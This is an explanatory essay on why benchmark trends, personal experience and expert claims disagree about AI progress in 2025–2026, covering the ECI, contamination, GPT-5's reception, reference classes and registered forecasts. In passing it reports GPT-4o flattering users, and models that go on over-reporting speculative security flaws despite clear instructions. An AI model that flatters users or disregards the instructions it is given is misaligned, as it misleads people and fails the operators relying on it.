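# Judging a year of AI progress: why benchmark trends, personal experience and expert claims disagree

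## What makes a year of AI progress a success or a disappointment?

Each December, researchers, journalists and investors look back at how far the frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) has moved. They mostly have in mind large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to predict text from enormous collections of it and that companies then train further to answer questions, write software and operate computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest ones, in competition with Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms. The best models at any given time are called frontier models.

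Leech and Raschka reached different verdicts on 2025 from the same releases and test results. In *AI in 2025*, Leech (2025) found AI "much more impressive but not proportionally more useful" than a year earlier. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) saw "no sign of progress saturating or slowing down". Both statements can be true, since Raschka is describing the pace of development and Leech is partly describing what people got out of it. But a reader who only wants to know whether 2025 was a good year for AI will get a different answer from each.

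A single model divided opinion in much the same way in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached new highs on professional and scientific tests at less than a third of its predecessor's cost per task, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). People with early access praised it for spotting problems that other models had missed, but also complained of unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and summaries that were hard to follow. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, and that he thought some reviewers had missed them. That may explain some of the complaints, though he conceded that ease of use still needed work. In *AI #197*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model was intelligent but concluded that it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness".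 He continued to work mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### The parts of a verdict

A verdict on a year of AI progress has four parts, and separating them makes disagreements easier to follow. The measure is the quantity the reviewer looks at, such as a test score, hours saved or revenue. The observed change is how much that quantity changed over the year. The baseline is the level or rate of change against which the reviewer judges the result. The weight is how much the measure matters to the reviewer. Reviewers usually state the measure and the change, but often leave readers to guess the baseline and the weight.

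One can write this down. If Δ is the observed change on a measure, b the change that the baseline implies and w the weight, then the verdict on that measure is w × (Δ − b), and the verdict on the year is the sum over all the measures that a person cares about:

V = w₁(Δ₁ − b₁) + w₂(Δ₂ − b₂) + …

A positive V means a good year. Nobody calculates V with real numbers, and doing so would be hard because there is no agreed way to convert points on a mathematics test into hours saved at the office. The weight may also vary, since the same rise may matter a lot to someone at one level and not at all at another. Two people can agree on every Δ and still get opposite signs for V because they use different weights.

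### A worked example

Suppose people compare AI models using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Over one year the best score rises from 50% to 70%, while forecasters had expected 65%. The year before, it had risen 30 points, from 20% to 50%. One potential user needs a score of 95% before she can hand over a job without checking the result.

Three different judgments of the rise from 50% to 70% are all factually correct. It was a slowdown, because it was ten points smaller than the previous year's rise. It also beat the forecast by five points. And it made no difference to the user, who could not rely on the system at 50% and still cannot at 70%.

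Changing the baseline alone can reverse the verdict. Suppose the score had risen from 5% to 10% and then to 20% in the two years before the big jump. The last three annual rises were then 5, 10 and 30 points, which average 15, so a rise of 20 is above average. The forecasters in the example may have simply added that average to 50% to get 65%. The set of past cases used to form an expectation about a new case is called its reference class. Here one person uses last year and another uses the last three years. Which is better depends on whether whatever produced the 30-point year is still at work, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

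A different measure can do the same, even with identical data. The failure rate fell from 80% to 50% in the previous year, a cut of 37.5%, and from 50% to 30% this year, a cut of 40%. Progress this year therefore looks slightly faster when measured by the percentage reduction in failures, although it looked slower when measured by the percentage points gained in the success rate.

The weight is different for a second user, whose jobs each take an hour by hand but only five minutes to check. He tries the model first and does the work himself when it fails. At a 50% success rate, a job takes him 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 minutes on average, and at 70% it takes 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 23 minutes. The year's improvement saves him 12 minutes per job, though it gave the first user nothing.

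A reviewer could use the same result from OSWorld, a real test, to write either a positive or a negative account of 2025. OSWorld sets tasks on ordinary computer software for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions rather than only giving answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists among the year's advances a rise in OSWorld accuracy from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. It adds that agents still fail about one attempt in three, which is nearly the same result expressed as a failure rate.

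### What can go wrong with the score

In practice, people can dispute the observed change, including the 70% taken for granted so far in the example. The field has terms for the reasons.

A model is always tested inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits, and its score depends on both. If the developer reports 70% with its own harness and an outside tester gets 62% with a plainer one, the same model has either beaten or missed a forecast of 65%, depending on which score is used. Stanford HAI notes that outside evaluators have documented models doing worse in independent testing than in their developers' reports.

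Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. If leaked questions account for 8 of the 20 points in the example, the real rise is 12, and the year falls short of the forecast after all. A related problem is benchmark-specific training, where a developer tunes a model to the kind of task a benchmark contains. This raises the model's score more than its wider ability, even if it has never seen the actual questions. Raschka chose "benchmaxxing", slang for an excessive focus on benchmark scores, as the word of the year for 2025.

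A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. The imaginary benchmark, now at 70%, has room for only one more 30-point year. After that, its curve would flatten even if AI kept improving, so the flattening would be little evidence about AI. Saturation can come quickly. Frontier models gained 30 points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be hard for AI, according to Stanford HAI. Test makers respond with harder or corrected versions, but scores on these can't be compared directly with earlier ones. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic reported 89.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1. Subtracting the earlier 66.3% from that score doesn't give a year's progress, because both the model and the version of the test have changed.

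Researchers have built two measures that avoid part of this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates from results on many benchmarks. Leech describes how in 2025 it covered 39 benchmarks and accounted for the difficulty of each, so hard tests can still separate models after easy ones no longer do. The other measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes. The measure has no built-in maximum of 100%, but testers can still run out of sufficiently long tasks. The best-known time horizon figures come from METR, an organisation that tests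 AI agents, and rest largely on well-specified software tasks started from scratch, which are very different from much paid work.

Reliability is how often a model succeeds when given the same kind of task repeatedly, and an average score can hide it. A score of 70% on a 100-task benchmark might mean that a model always solves 70 tasks and never solves the other 30, or that it solves each task in seven out of ten attempts. A user who knows which 70 tasks the first model solves can delegate those without checking the results, but would have to check everything the second model does.

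### The evidence people bring

People judge a year of AI progress using five kinds of evidence. Benchmark tests give different models the same tasks, so their results can be compared, but they cover only work that someone has found a way to score. First-hand use is closer to measuring usefulness, meaning the time saved or value added on a user's actual tasks, but users can report only perceived usefulness, which is their own belief about that benefit and may be wrong. Registered forecasts are predictions recorded before the event with a stated rule for deciding whether they came true, so people can't adjust their expectations afterwards. Economic figures show whether people pay for AI and get something done with it, though companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rather than revenue booked over a year. Experts and executives may know things that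 outsiders don't, but their statements may also reflect their own interests.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an example of the last kind on 1 December 2026, when he called the pace of progress "astonishing" and said that it had accelerated during the year, as ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports. He has seen unreleased models, but he was speaking at a conference of Amazon Web Services, with which OpenAI had just extended a commercial partnership. His claim of acceleration includes no measure or baseline, so listeners cannot check it as it stands.

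The stated rule in a registered forecast can determine whether the forecast counts as correct. Google announced its model Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 but limited access to selected cybersecurity defenders, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026), a Japanese news digest. TecAdmin dates the general release to 10 November. A summer prediction that Google would release such a model by the end of October would have been right or wrong depending on how it had defined "release".

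### The main models of 2025 and 2026

The table gives the releases that come up most often in arguments about the two years. Figures in brackets are days of the month.

| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | | | | DeepSeek-R1 (20) |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | |
| Mar 2025 | | | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25) | |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | | | Llama 4 (Meta) |
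| May 2025 | | Claude Opus 4 | | |
| Jul 2025 | | | | Grok 4 (xAI) |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | | | |
| Sep 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29) | | |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 (12) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | | |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | | | |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | | |
| Jun 2026 | | Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 | | |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 (9) | | | |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (3), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22), GPT-6.1 Sol (29) | Claude Fable 5.1 (1), Opus 5.5 (22) | | |
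| Oct 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra (26) | | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder (Meta), Mistral Large 4 (29) |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17) | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 (9) | Gemini 4 Carbon (10), Hydrogen (12), Neon (18) | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba, 16) |

DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, strongly influenced AI development in 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek showed that developers could train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the model for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. Raschka writes that essentially every major developer then released its own reasoning model. GPT-4.5 followed the older approach of making models larger. It was rumoured to be much larger than GPT-4, and people thought the gain was poor value for the training budget.

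OpenAI's most capable model line in 2026 is Astra, and Sol is its cheaper line for everyday work. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Google calls Carbon its most powerful model and offers Hydrogen for quick everyday tasks and Neon as a fast model for complex work (*The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*, 2026).

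The crowded bottom rows of the table are weak evidence of acceleration, because a count of releases gives a cheaper variant the same credit as a new flagship. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counted 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them since 7 October. Some releases mainly lower the price. OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol as coming close to Astra's intelligence at one-fifth of the price. Similarly, Willison (2026) calculated in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra per token, the fragment of text in which companies bill for use. Anyone who follows only the top score will see almost no progress in a release like GPT-6.1 Sol, but for a company that runs such models all day, an 80% price cut may have been the best news of the autumn.

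## Why did informed observers reach opposite verdicts on the same year?

Reviewers judged the same 2025 results by different standards. Some compared them with 2024, others with the whole history of language models, and others with the needs of their own business or the predictions of AI's critics. A few asked only whether AI had come closer to working without human help, and they gave little weight to most of the year's records.

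### Two baselines in one review

In *AI in 2025*, Leech listed arguments for and against the claim that capabilities had grown faster than their trend, and he used a different baseline for each side. He compared 2025 with 2024, which he called "insanely fast", to argue against the claim. To argue for it, he compared 2025 with earlier jumps in the history of language models and found it "as fast as ever, or more".

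The ECI supports both comparisons. In Epoch AI's published scores, the record was 126.2 at the end of 2023, 142.7 at the end of 2024 and 155.1 at the end of 2025, so it rose 16.5 points in 2024 and only 12.4 in 2025. But Epoch puts the pace for models without reasoning at about 6 points a year, and the record rose about twice that fast in 2025.

Even the comparison with 2024 depends on when the year starts. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. The record rose 3.8 points in the twelve months before that date and 20 points in the twelve months after it. Progress therefore looks much faster in the second period if you count from September to September, but counting by calendar year puts most of that jump in 2024 and shows a slowdown in 2025.

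A reviewer's verdict also depends on when they write. GPT-5 took the record to 150.0 in August 2025, and by mid-November the record had risen only to 150.3, so a reviewer writing early that month had decent grounds for reporting a stall. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro then added 4.8 points in less than four weeks.

Leech also doubts the scores. He guesses, with low confidence, that apparent progress divides into four equal parts: real general improvement, hidden contamination, training aimed at benchmark examples, and training aimed at a narrow set of useful tasks. Taken literally, this would leave about 3 of the year's 12.4 ECI points as general improvement, though the fourth part is also real progress for anyone who has those tasks. Comparing the year with 2024 would require discounting the 2024 figure too, and nobody knows by how much.

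Some of his other counterarguments are about whether the pace can last, rather than how fast progress was in 2025. Reinforcement learning drove much of the year's improvement, and he cites an estimate that a model learns between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less per hour from it than from training on worked examples. If that is right, developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning as they did in 2025.

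On the other side, Leech lists gains that public scores tend not to reflect. OpenAI did not release an experimental model that did well enough to win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and companies often serve customers cheaper versions of their best systems. Coding and web search agents became useful, though other kinds of agents improved little. Leech began using language models for actual tasks in May, mostly because search agents had become better than Google, which was declining. GPT-5 cost a quarter as much per token as GPT-4o had a year earlier, but it often used more than four times as many tokens, so a customer's bill might not have fallen.

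He suggests that the real competition may have narrowed to automating AI research, which most users would never notice. Another possibility is that models became more uneven. ADeLe, a testing method that rates models on 18 abilities, offers some support for this. By Leech's calculation, GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 each matched or beat their predecessors on every ability, but o3 did worse than its predecessor on two of the 18 (11%). Someone whose work depended on either of those two abilities could fairly call o3 a step backwards.

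Programmers objected to Leech's verdict in the comments under the review. One wrote that it "dramatically understates what progress feels like for programmers". A year earlier, this commenter had typed code into an editor, but now they described what they needed, ran the result and went through a few rounds of corrections. They likened the change to moving from assembly language, in which programmers spell out each step for the processor, to a modern programming language, a shift that had taken forty years. Another argument in the thread was that people start using a tool once its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so steady improvement can suddenly change what they do with it. On this view, coding had crossed that threshold, but many other skills had not.

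Leech agreed that coding was the exception, so his remaining disagreement with the programmers is mostly about how much weight to give it. Someone who writes software all day gives coding nearly all the weight, while Leech was trying to average over everything people might want from AI.

### A private test that gave the opposite result

In June 2024 four friends founded a start-up to search large codebases for security flaws. They hoped to replace much of the work of human penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. No public benchmark covered the hard parts of this work, so the company built its own test. The hard parts are navigating a codebase too large to read at once, working out what the application is supposed to protect, and understanding it well enough to see where that protection fails.

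Soon afterwards, the company replaced the parts of its service that ran on GPT-4o with Anthropic's newly released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores on the private test quickly approached the maximum. The tool made fewer basic mistakes and got better at describing flaws and estimating their severity. Over the following months the company tried nearly every major release. It saw a minor gain from the next version of Claude and a smaller one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nothing else made a significant difference, including OpenAI's new reasoning models. In spring 2025 one of the founders wrote publicly that the gains companies were reporting did not reflect economic usefulness or generality.

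The company's experience is almost the reverse of the ECI record. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4o at 128.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0, a difference well within the margin of error, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.8. The company got its biggest improvement from the 1.2-point step between the first two models, and very little from later steps that added up to 11.8 points.

The founder considered several explanations. Companies might have trained their models on the benchmark answers, or the benchmarks might resemble school exams too closely to track useful work. The models might also have become smarter without getting better at following instructions. The start-up's customers were overworked security engineers who wanted to hear only about flaws in live products, ideally ones that an attacker could reach from the internet. Even after a full explanation of this, the models kept reporting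 things that might conceivably be a problem. The founder suspected that developers had trained them to sound smart in conversation, a habit that is only a small annoyance in a chat but becomes a serious fault when the model is part of a larger system.

One reader replied that all this showed only that reasoning models had not helped with one application, for which the Claude line was still best. The reader found this unsurprising because o1 was a poor agent without software built specially for it. METR had found that OpenAI's reasoning models worked best with a substantially different kind of harness. A company that has spent months fitting its software to one model will tend to underrate another that behaves differently. The start-up had also not tried GPT-4.5, which was too expensive to deploy. The founder later softened the wording about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saying it was better but a smaller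 leap than its predecessors.

The reply is convincing about how far the result generalises, but it doesn't account for the result itself. Someone else who worked on finding security flaws had seen the same pattern, and could not tell whether the newer models lacked the ability or needed different instructions. Founders in other industries had reported similar experiences. By contrast, an employee of a market-research firm said that in about six months AI had gone from the subject of a one-hour training session to a tool that could automate about half of the firm's work for $50 per person per month. An OpenAI employee who ran evaluations thought recent progress was "narrow", with overwhelming evidence of large gains in mathematics and tightly defined coding but weaker evidence for broader tasks.

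Security work then changed quickly. A reader later asked whether the start-up's experience was still the same after Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Someone evidently from the company replied that it was completely different, and that OpenAI's latest coding models were finding extraordinary vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could discover software vulnerabilities on its own. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

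That count measures ability imperfectly. Anthropic's partners had a new tool and years of old code to run it on, so part of the surge may be a backlog that will clear. The number of disclosures also depends on how many people are looking. Even so, the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress on tests would never carry over to this kind of work. The founder's verdict may well have been right about the models available in early 2025 and wrong only if read as a forecast.

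### Autonomy, and the record of the critics

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, judged the models of early 2025 by whether they were becoming generally more intelligent and able to act on their own. He expected newer models to bring higher scores and small conveniences but "nothing paradigm-shifting". He argued that a model can solve only problems whose solutions were in its training data, and close variants of them. A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, but a language model may fail at it. In his view, training with checkable answers increases the number of mathematics and coding problems a model can solve but still leaves gaps between them. On a long job, each step takes the model further from anything it has memorised, and eventually it loses track of what it is doing.

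He also thinks people are poor judges of how clever a model is. A pleasant personality sways them, and they do much of the thinking themselves when they pick the sensible reading of a vague answer or the one good idea in a list.

If most valuable work lies close to what training has covered, AI could transform whole occupations without ever having the kind of intelligence that Ruthenis is looking for. He accepts some of this, since he expects language models to be very useful tools throughout the economy by the 2030s. But he doesn't count that as progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work.

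When readers asked what would change his mind, one complained that passing the proposed tests would amount to having AGI. Another defended him because easier milestones have misled people before. For example, experts once wrongly thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. The defender accepted that, without easier milestones, we might not see AGI coming until the last moment. By this standard, every year before AGI arrives gets the same verdict, so an annual review is almost pointless.

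Journalist Kelsey Piper compared 2025 with what critics had predicted. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, Piper (2025) was struck by how badly predictions based on general feeling had done. Dislike of AI, which she considers reasonable, had led people to assume that it must be incompetent or useless. She concluded that AI wasn't "going away or even slowing down". The critics she has in mind expected so little that a year can exceed their predictions without being remarkable.

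Reviewers had split similarly over 2024. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, an essay by a freelance journalist, appeared soon after OpenAI announced o3 that December. Ordinary users were still laughing at chatbots that could not count the letters in "strawberry", while the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. The day after the o3 announcement, several leading American newspapers and magazines ran headlines suggesting a slowdown. The journalist, who had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, now admitted to having been wrong.

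The essay cited a study in which AI appeared to help materials scientists discover 44% more materials. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has since said that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. This doesn't affect the benchmark results, but it removes the best support for the claim that AI was already speeding up science.

### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after a campaign that encouraged high expectations. Altman compared it with the first iPhone to have a high-resolution Retina display and called it "something that I just don't wanna ever have to go back from". The night before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. *GPT-5 failed the hype test* (Field, 2025) describes one user who felt as if it were Christmas Eve. At the unveiling, Altman used GPT-3 as a point of comparison,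 likening it to talking to a high school student (Smith, 2025, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*), but few people in the audience would have been using GPT-3 the week before.

GPT-5 was poorly received. After its release, bettors on Polymarket favored Google to have the best model by the end of the month, according to VentureBeat (2025). Many users were upset instead that OpenAI had taken away the older models they liked, which some had used as friends or therapists. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) called the result a "product and trust crisis". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* presented the episode as the moment when an industry obsessed with benchmarks discovered that real people were using its products.

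The table compares GPT-5 with three earlier OpenAI models, using Epoch AI's ECI scores. The last column divides GPT-5's gain over each model by the time elapsed.

| Earlier model | Days before GPT-5 | GPT-5's gain in ECI points | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 58 | 2.5 | 15.7 |
| o1 | 233 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 877 | 23.8 | 9.9 |

GPT-5's score of 150 means nothing on its own, because Epoch AI chose it. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that every other model's score follows from those two. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, and they shift a little when Epoch adds data. Another edition of the scores puts GPT-4 slightly lower, which makes GPT-5's lead over it 24.2 points.

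Someone who already paid for o3-pro saw an improvement of 2.5 points with GPT-5. The gain may not be real, because Epoch's 90% confidence interval for o3-pro (146.0 to 151.3) includes GPT-5's score. It was reasonable to be disappointed. But o3-pro was only two months old, so this comparison gives the fastest pace of improvement of the three. The gain over GPT-4 was almost ten times as large but took nearly two and a half years.

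On this index GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend. Epoch describes the highest score as having risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The result is similar if GPT-5 and all later models are left out. A line from o1-mini, the first record-setting reasoning model, through o3-pro reaches 149.8 on the day of GPT-5's release, 0.2 points below GPT-5's actual score. Nobody could have made this calculation at the time, because Epoch published the index only after GPT-5 came out. The scores also have such wide margins of error that a match this close is probably partly luck. But it does suggest that GPT-5 kept up with the trend even though it fell short of its publicity.

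The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also compares better with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 than GPT-5's reception would suggest. Leech puts the earlier jump very roughly at 20 to 40 points, and the later one falls near the bottom of that range. The range is shaky, though, because two estimates of GPT-2's score were 48 and 85. OpenAI and its competitors released many more models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than in the days of GPT-3, so by August 2025 anyone who had kept up had already seen most of the improvement.

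Users who had not kept up with new models should have noticed the biggest difference, because they moved to GPT-5 from GPT-4o, which scored about 129 on the ECI. But many of them wanted GPT-4o back. Leech points out that users still preferred GPT-4o when they didn't know which model was which. He attributes this partly to its style and partly to its flattery, neither of which raises its ECI score.

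It is also unclear how many users used the version of GPT-5 that Epoch scored. GPT-5 came with a router, software that selects either a quick answer or longer reasoning for each request. Epoch's score of 150 is for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, so people whose questions mostly went to the quick version were judging a different version from the one Epoch scored.

Ruthenis had predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. GPT-5 gained 12.4 ECI points and GPT-4.5 gained 11.4, so the prediction narrowly failed, although the margins of error are too wide for a one-point difference to mean much. He would not accept the ECI as a test anyway, since he had expected "meaningless benchmark jumps". He had also guessed that OpenAI would use the name GPT-5 for a combination of its existing products instead of a vastly larger model, and the router fits that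 description fairly well.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers have argued about this sort of difficulty for well over a century. Suppose an insurer wants to know how long a man will live. He belongs to four groups with different average lifespans: fifty-year-olds, smokers, marathon runners and people from long-lived families. The insurer could look only at people who share all his characteristics, but if it lists enough of them, he will be the only person in the group and there will be no average to use.

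Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that other leading accounts of probability face versions of this problem, not only those that define probability as a frequency. Hájek distinguishes what the probability really is from which probability should guide someone's beliefs. He thinks the first question has a fairly clean solution: there is a probability given that the man smokes, another given that he runs marathons, and no further "true" one. The second is harder, because the insurer still needs one probability to set a price.

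Likewise, GPT-5's improvement can only be measured relative to another model. It was 2.5 points over o3-pro and 23.8 points over GPT-4. Someone deciding whether to buy GPT-5, or what to expect from the next model, still has to choose a comparison.

Psychologists have good evidence that people would often make better judgments if they looked at comparable cases. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) describes a team writing a school curriculum that estimated it would need 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished after eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo call estimating from the details of a project the inside view, and estimating from similar cases the outside view.

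The expert in that story could easily choose a reference class because other teams were doing nearly the same thing. With AI, people can choose very different classes and claim the authority of the outside view for each. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people had come to use the phrase for trend extrapolation, loose analogies, deference to experts and much else. Evidence that one of these methods works is not evidence that the others do. He recommended dropping the phrase and saying exactly what one had done, for example "I extended the record scores since September 2024".

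### Which comparison is the right one?

Most customers compare a new model with the previous release, but the amount of progress between releases has become very uneven. GPT-4 held the ECI record for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the record-holder has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model has held the record for about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the record rises by less than 2 points in seven weeks. If developers release models twice as often while progress continues at the same pace, each release will look half as impressive.

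Model generations give a clearer signal because they span more time, but companies decide what to call a generation. If OpenAI had named o1 "GPT-5", the public might have seen a big jump in December 2024 and a modest update the following August.

Human professional performance is a standard that doesn't change when new models are released, and it matters most to an employer who wants to hand a job over to AI. The founder of the security start-up used this standard when he said that progress on the company's tasks seemed to be levelling off below professional level. Like the 95% target in the earlier example, it can hide years of improvement. The ECI has no human score, so it can't settle whether AI has reached professional level.

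In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider AI's effect on society as a whole and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology in their sense can still be important. They distinguish between inventing methods, building applications and spreading those applications through the economy. They expect the last of these to take decades because organisations, habits and laws change slowly. Factories took around forty years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working around it. On this view, one should expect a year of spectacular test results to bring only modest economic change.

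The argument also has limits when applied to future AI. Leech notes that Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about the current kind of AI. If AI came to reorganise businesses itself, the history of electric motors would be a much weaker guide. Leech also notes that people in Washington had used the phrase as an excuse for doing little.

Observers who look to history also choose different technologies to compare with AI. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes two precedents that point in opposite directions. One is chip-making, where each generation of computers helps engineers design the next, so progress leads to further progress. The other is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. An intelligent observer in the mid-1960s might have expected a base on the Moon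 and people on Mars. Within five more years the share had halved, and no one has walked on the Moon since 1972.

Both precedents fit what was known about language models at the time. The cost of the most expensive training run had risen from a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to a few tens of millions five years later, which resembles the Moon programme. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned from its own correct answers to hard problems, which resembles chip-making. Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic, concluded that people should keep very wide margins of error. He said he would become much more sceptical of the chip-making precedent if nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one.

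None of these classes is right for every question, but most practical questions have one that suits them quite well. A customer deciding whether to upgrade should compare the new model with the one she already has. An analyst asking whether progress has slowed should use a trend over several years, because any single release is mostly noise. An employer thinking about replacing a contractor should compare the model with the contractor. Much of the disagreement over GPT-5 came from people answering one of these questions and presenting the result as an answer to another.

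The question being asked does not always determine which precedent to use. Carlini's two precedents both address whether rapid progress will continue, and choosing between them requires evidence about what is causing the progress. The same problem arose on a smaller scale with GPT-5 in August 2025. Someone who grouped it with all the models since GPT-4, and assumed the 6-point yearly gain of models without reasoning, would have expected a score of about 141, while someone who grouped it only with reasoning models would have expected about 150. The reasoning group was much smaller, with only five record-setters in nine months, but it was the better guide because reasoning had changed the pace of progress.

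### The same split in 2026

The ECI record rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 with the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is a rate of 15 points a year, close enough to the earlier trend of 14 that the difference means little. Language models had improved for another half-year, contrary to predictions that progress would stall. But the index showed no acceleration, although some people had expected AI to speed up its own development and Altman had claimed in December that progress had sped up during the year.

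Yet the surge in disclosed vulnerabilities happened in the same six months. A security engineer could call that period a revolution while an analyst watching the index called it business as usual, much as programmers and Leech had disagreed about 2025.

Opinions may also have differed because many people don't use the best model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant, a version for quick answers, in May. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, while Instant scored 143.6, barely above o1 from December 2024. That gap is more than a year of progress at the recent pace, so two people who both said they had tried GPT-5.5 could have been judging models of very different ability.

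## How did the year compare with forecasts registered in advance?

Most reviewers of 2025 chose a baseline after seeing the results. People's memories of what they expected tend to shift once they know what happened, and nobody else can check them, so someone who found GPT-5 disappointing may sincerely misremember what they expected. A registered forecast is recorded before the results are known, so it doesn't shift and others can check it.

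Writing a forecast down doesn't make it a sensible baseline, though. The same year's progress can exceed pessimists' forecasts and fall short of enthusiasts', so the comparison depends heavily on whom the organisers asked. It also depends on what they asked. Checkable questions are easiest to write about things that are already measured, such as benchmark scores, which may not be what people most want to know about. Someone also has to decide what the outcome was, sometimes after the test itself has changed.

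### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to predict where a range of measures would stand on 31 December 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, reports that most of them came through AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

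Half of the forecasters thought that by 2030 developers would build machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% thought this would happen by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch thinks the group probably expected more near-term progress than almost anyone else, so its forecasts should have been hard for actual progress to exceed.

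| Question | Value when forecasting | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
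| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecaster did well, even though reviewers disagreed about whether the year's progress had been fast. The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too low for OSWorld and somewhat too high for SWE-bench. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a solution by human experts scores 1.

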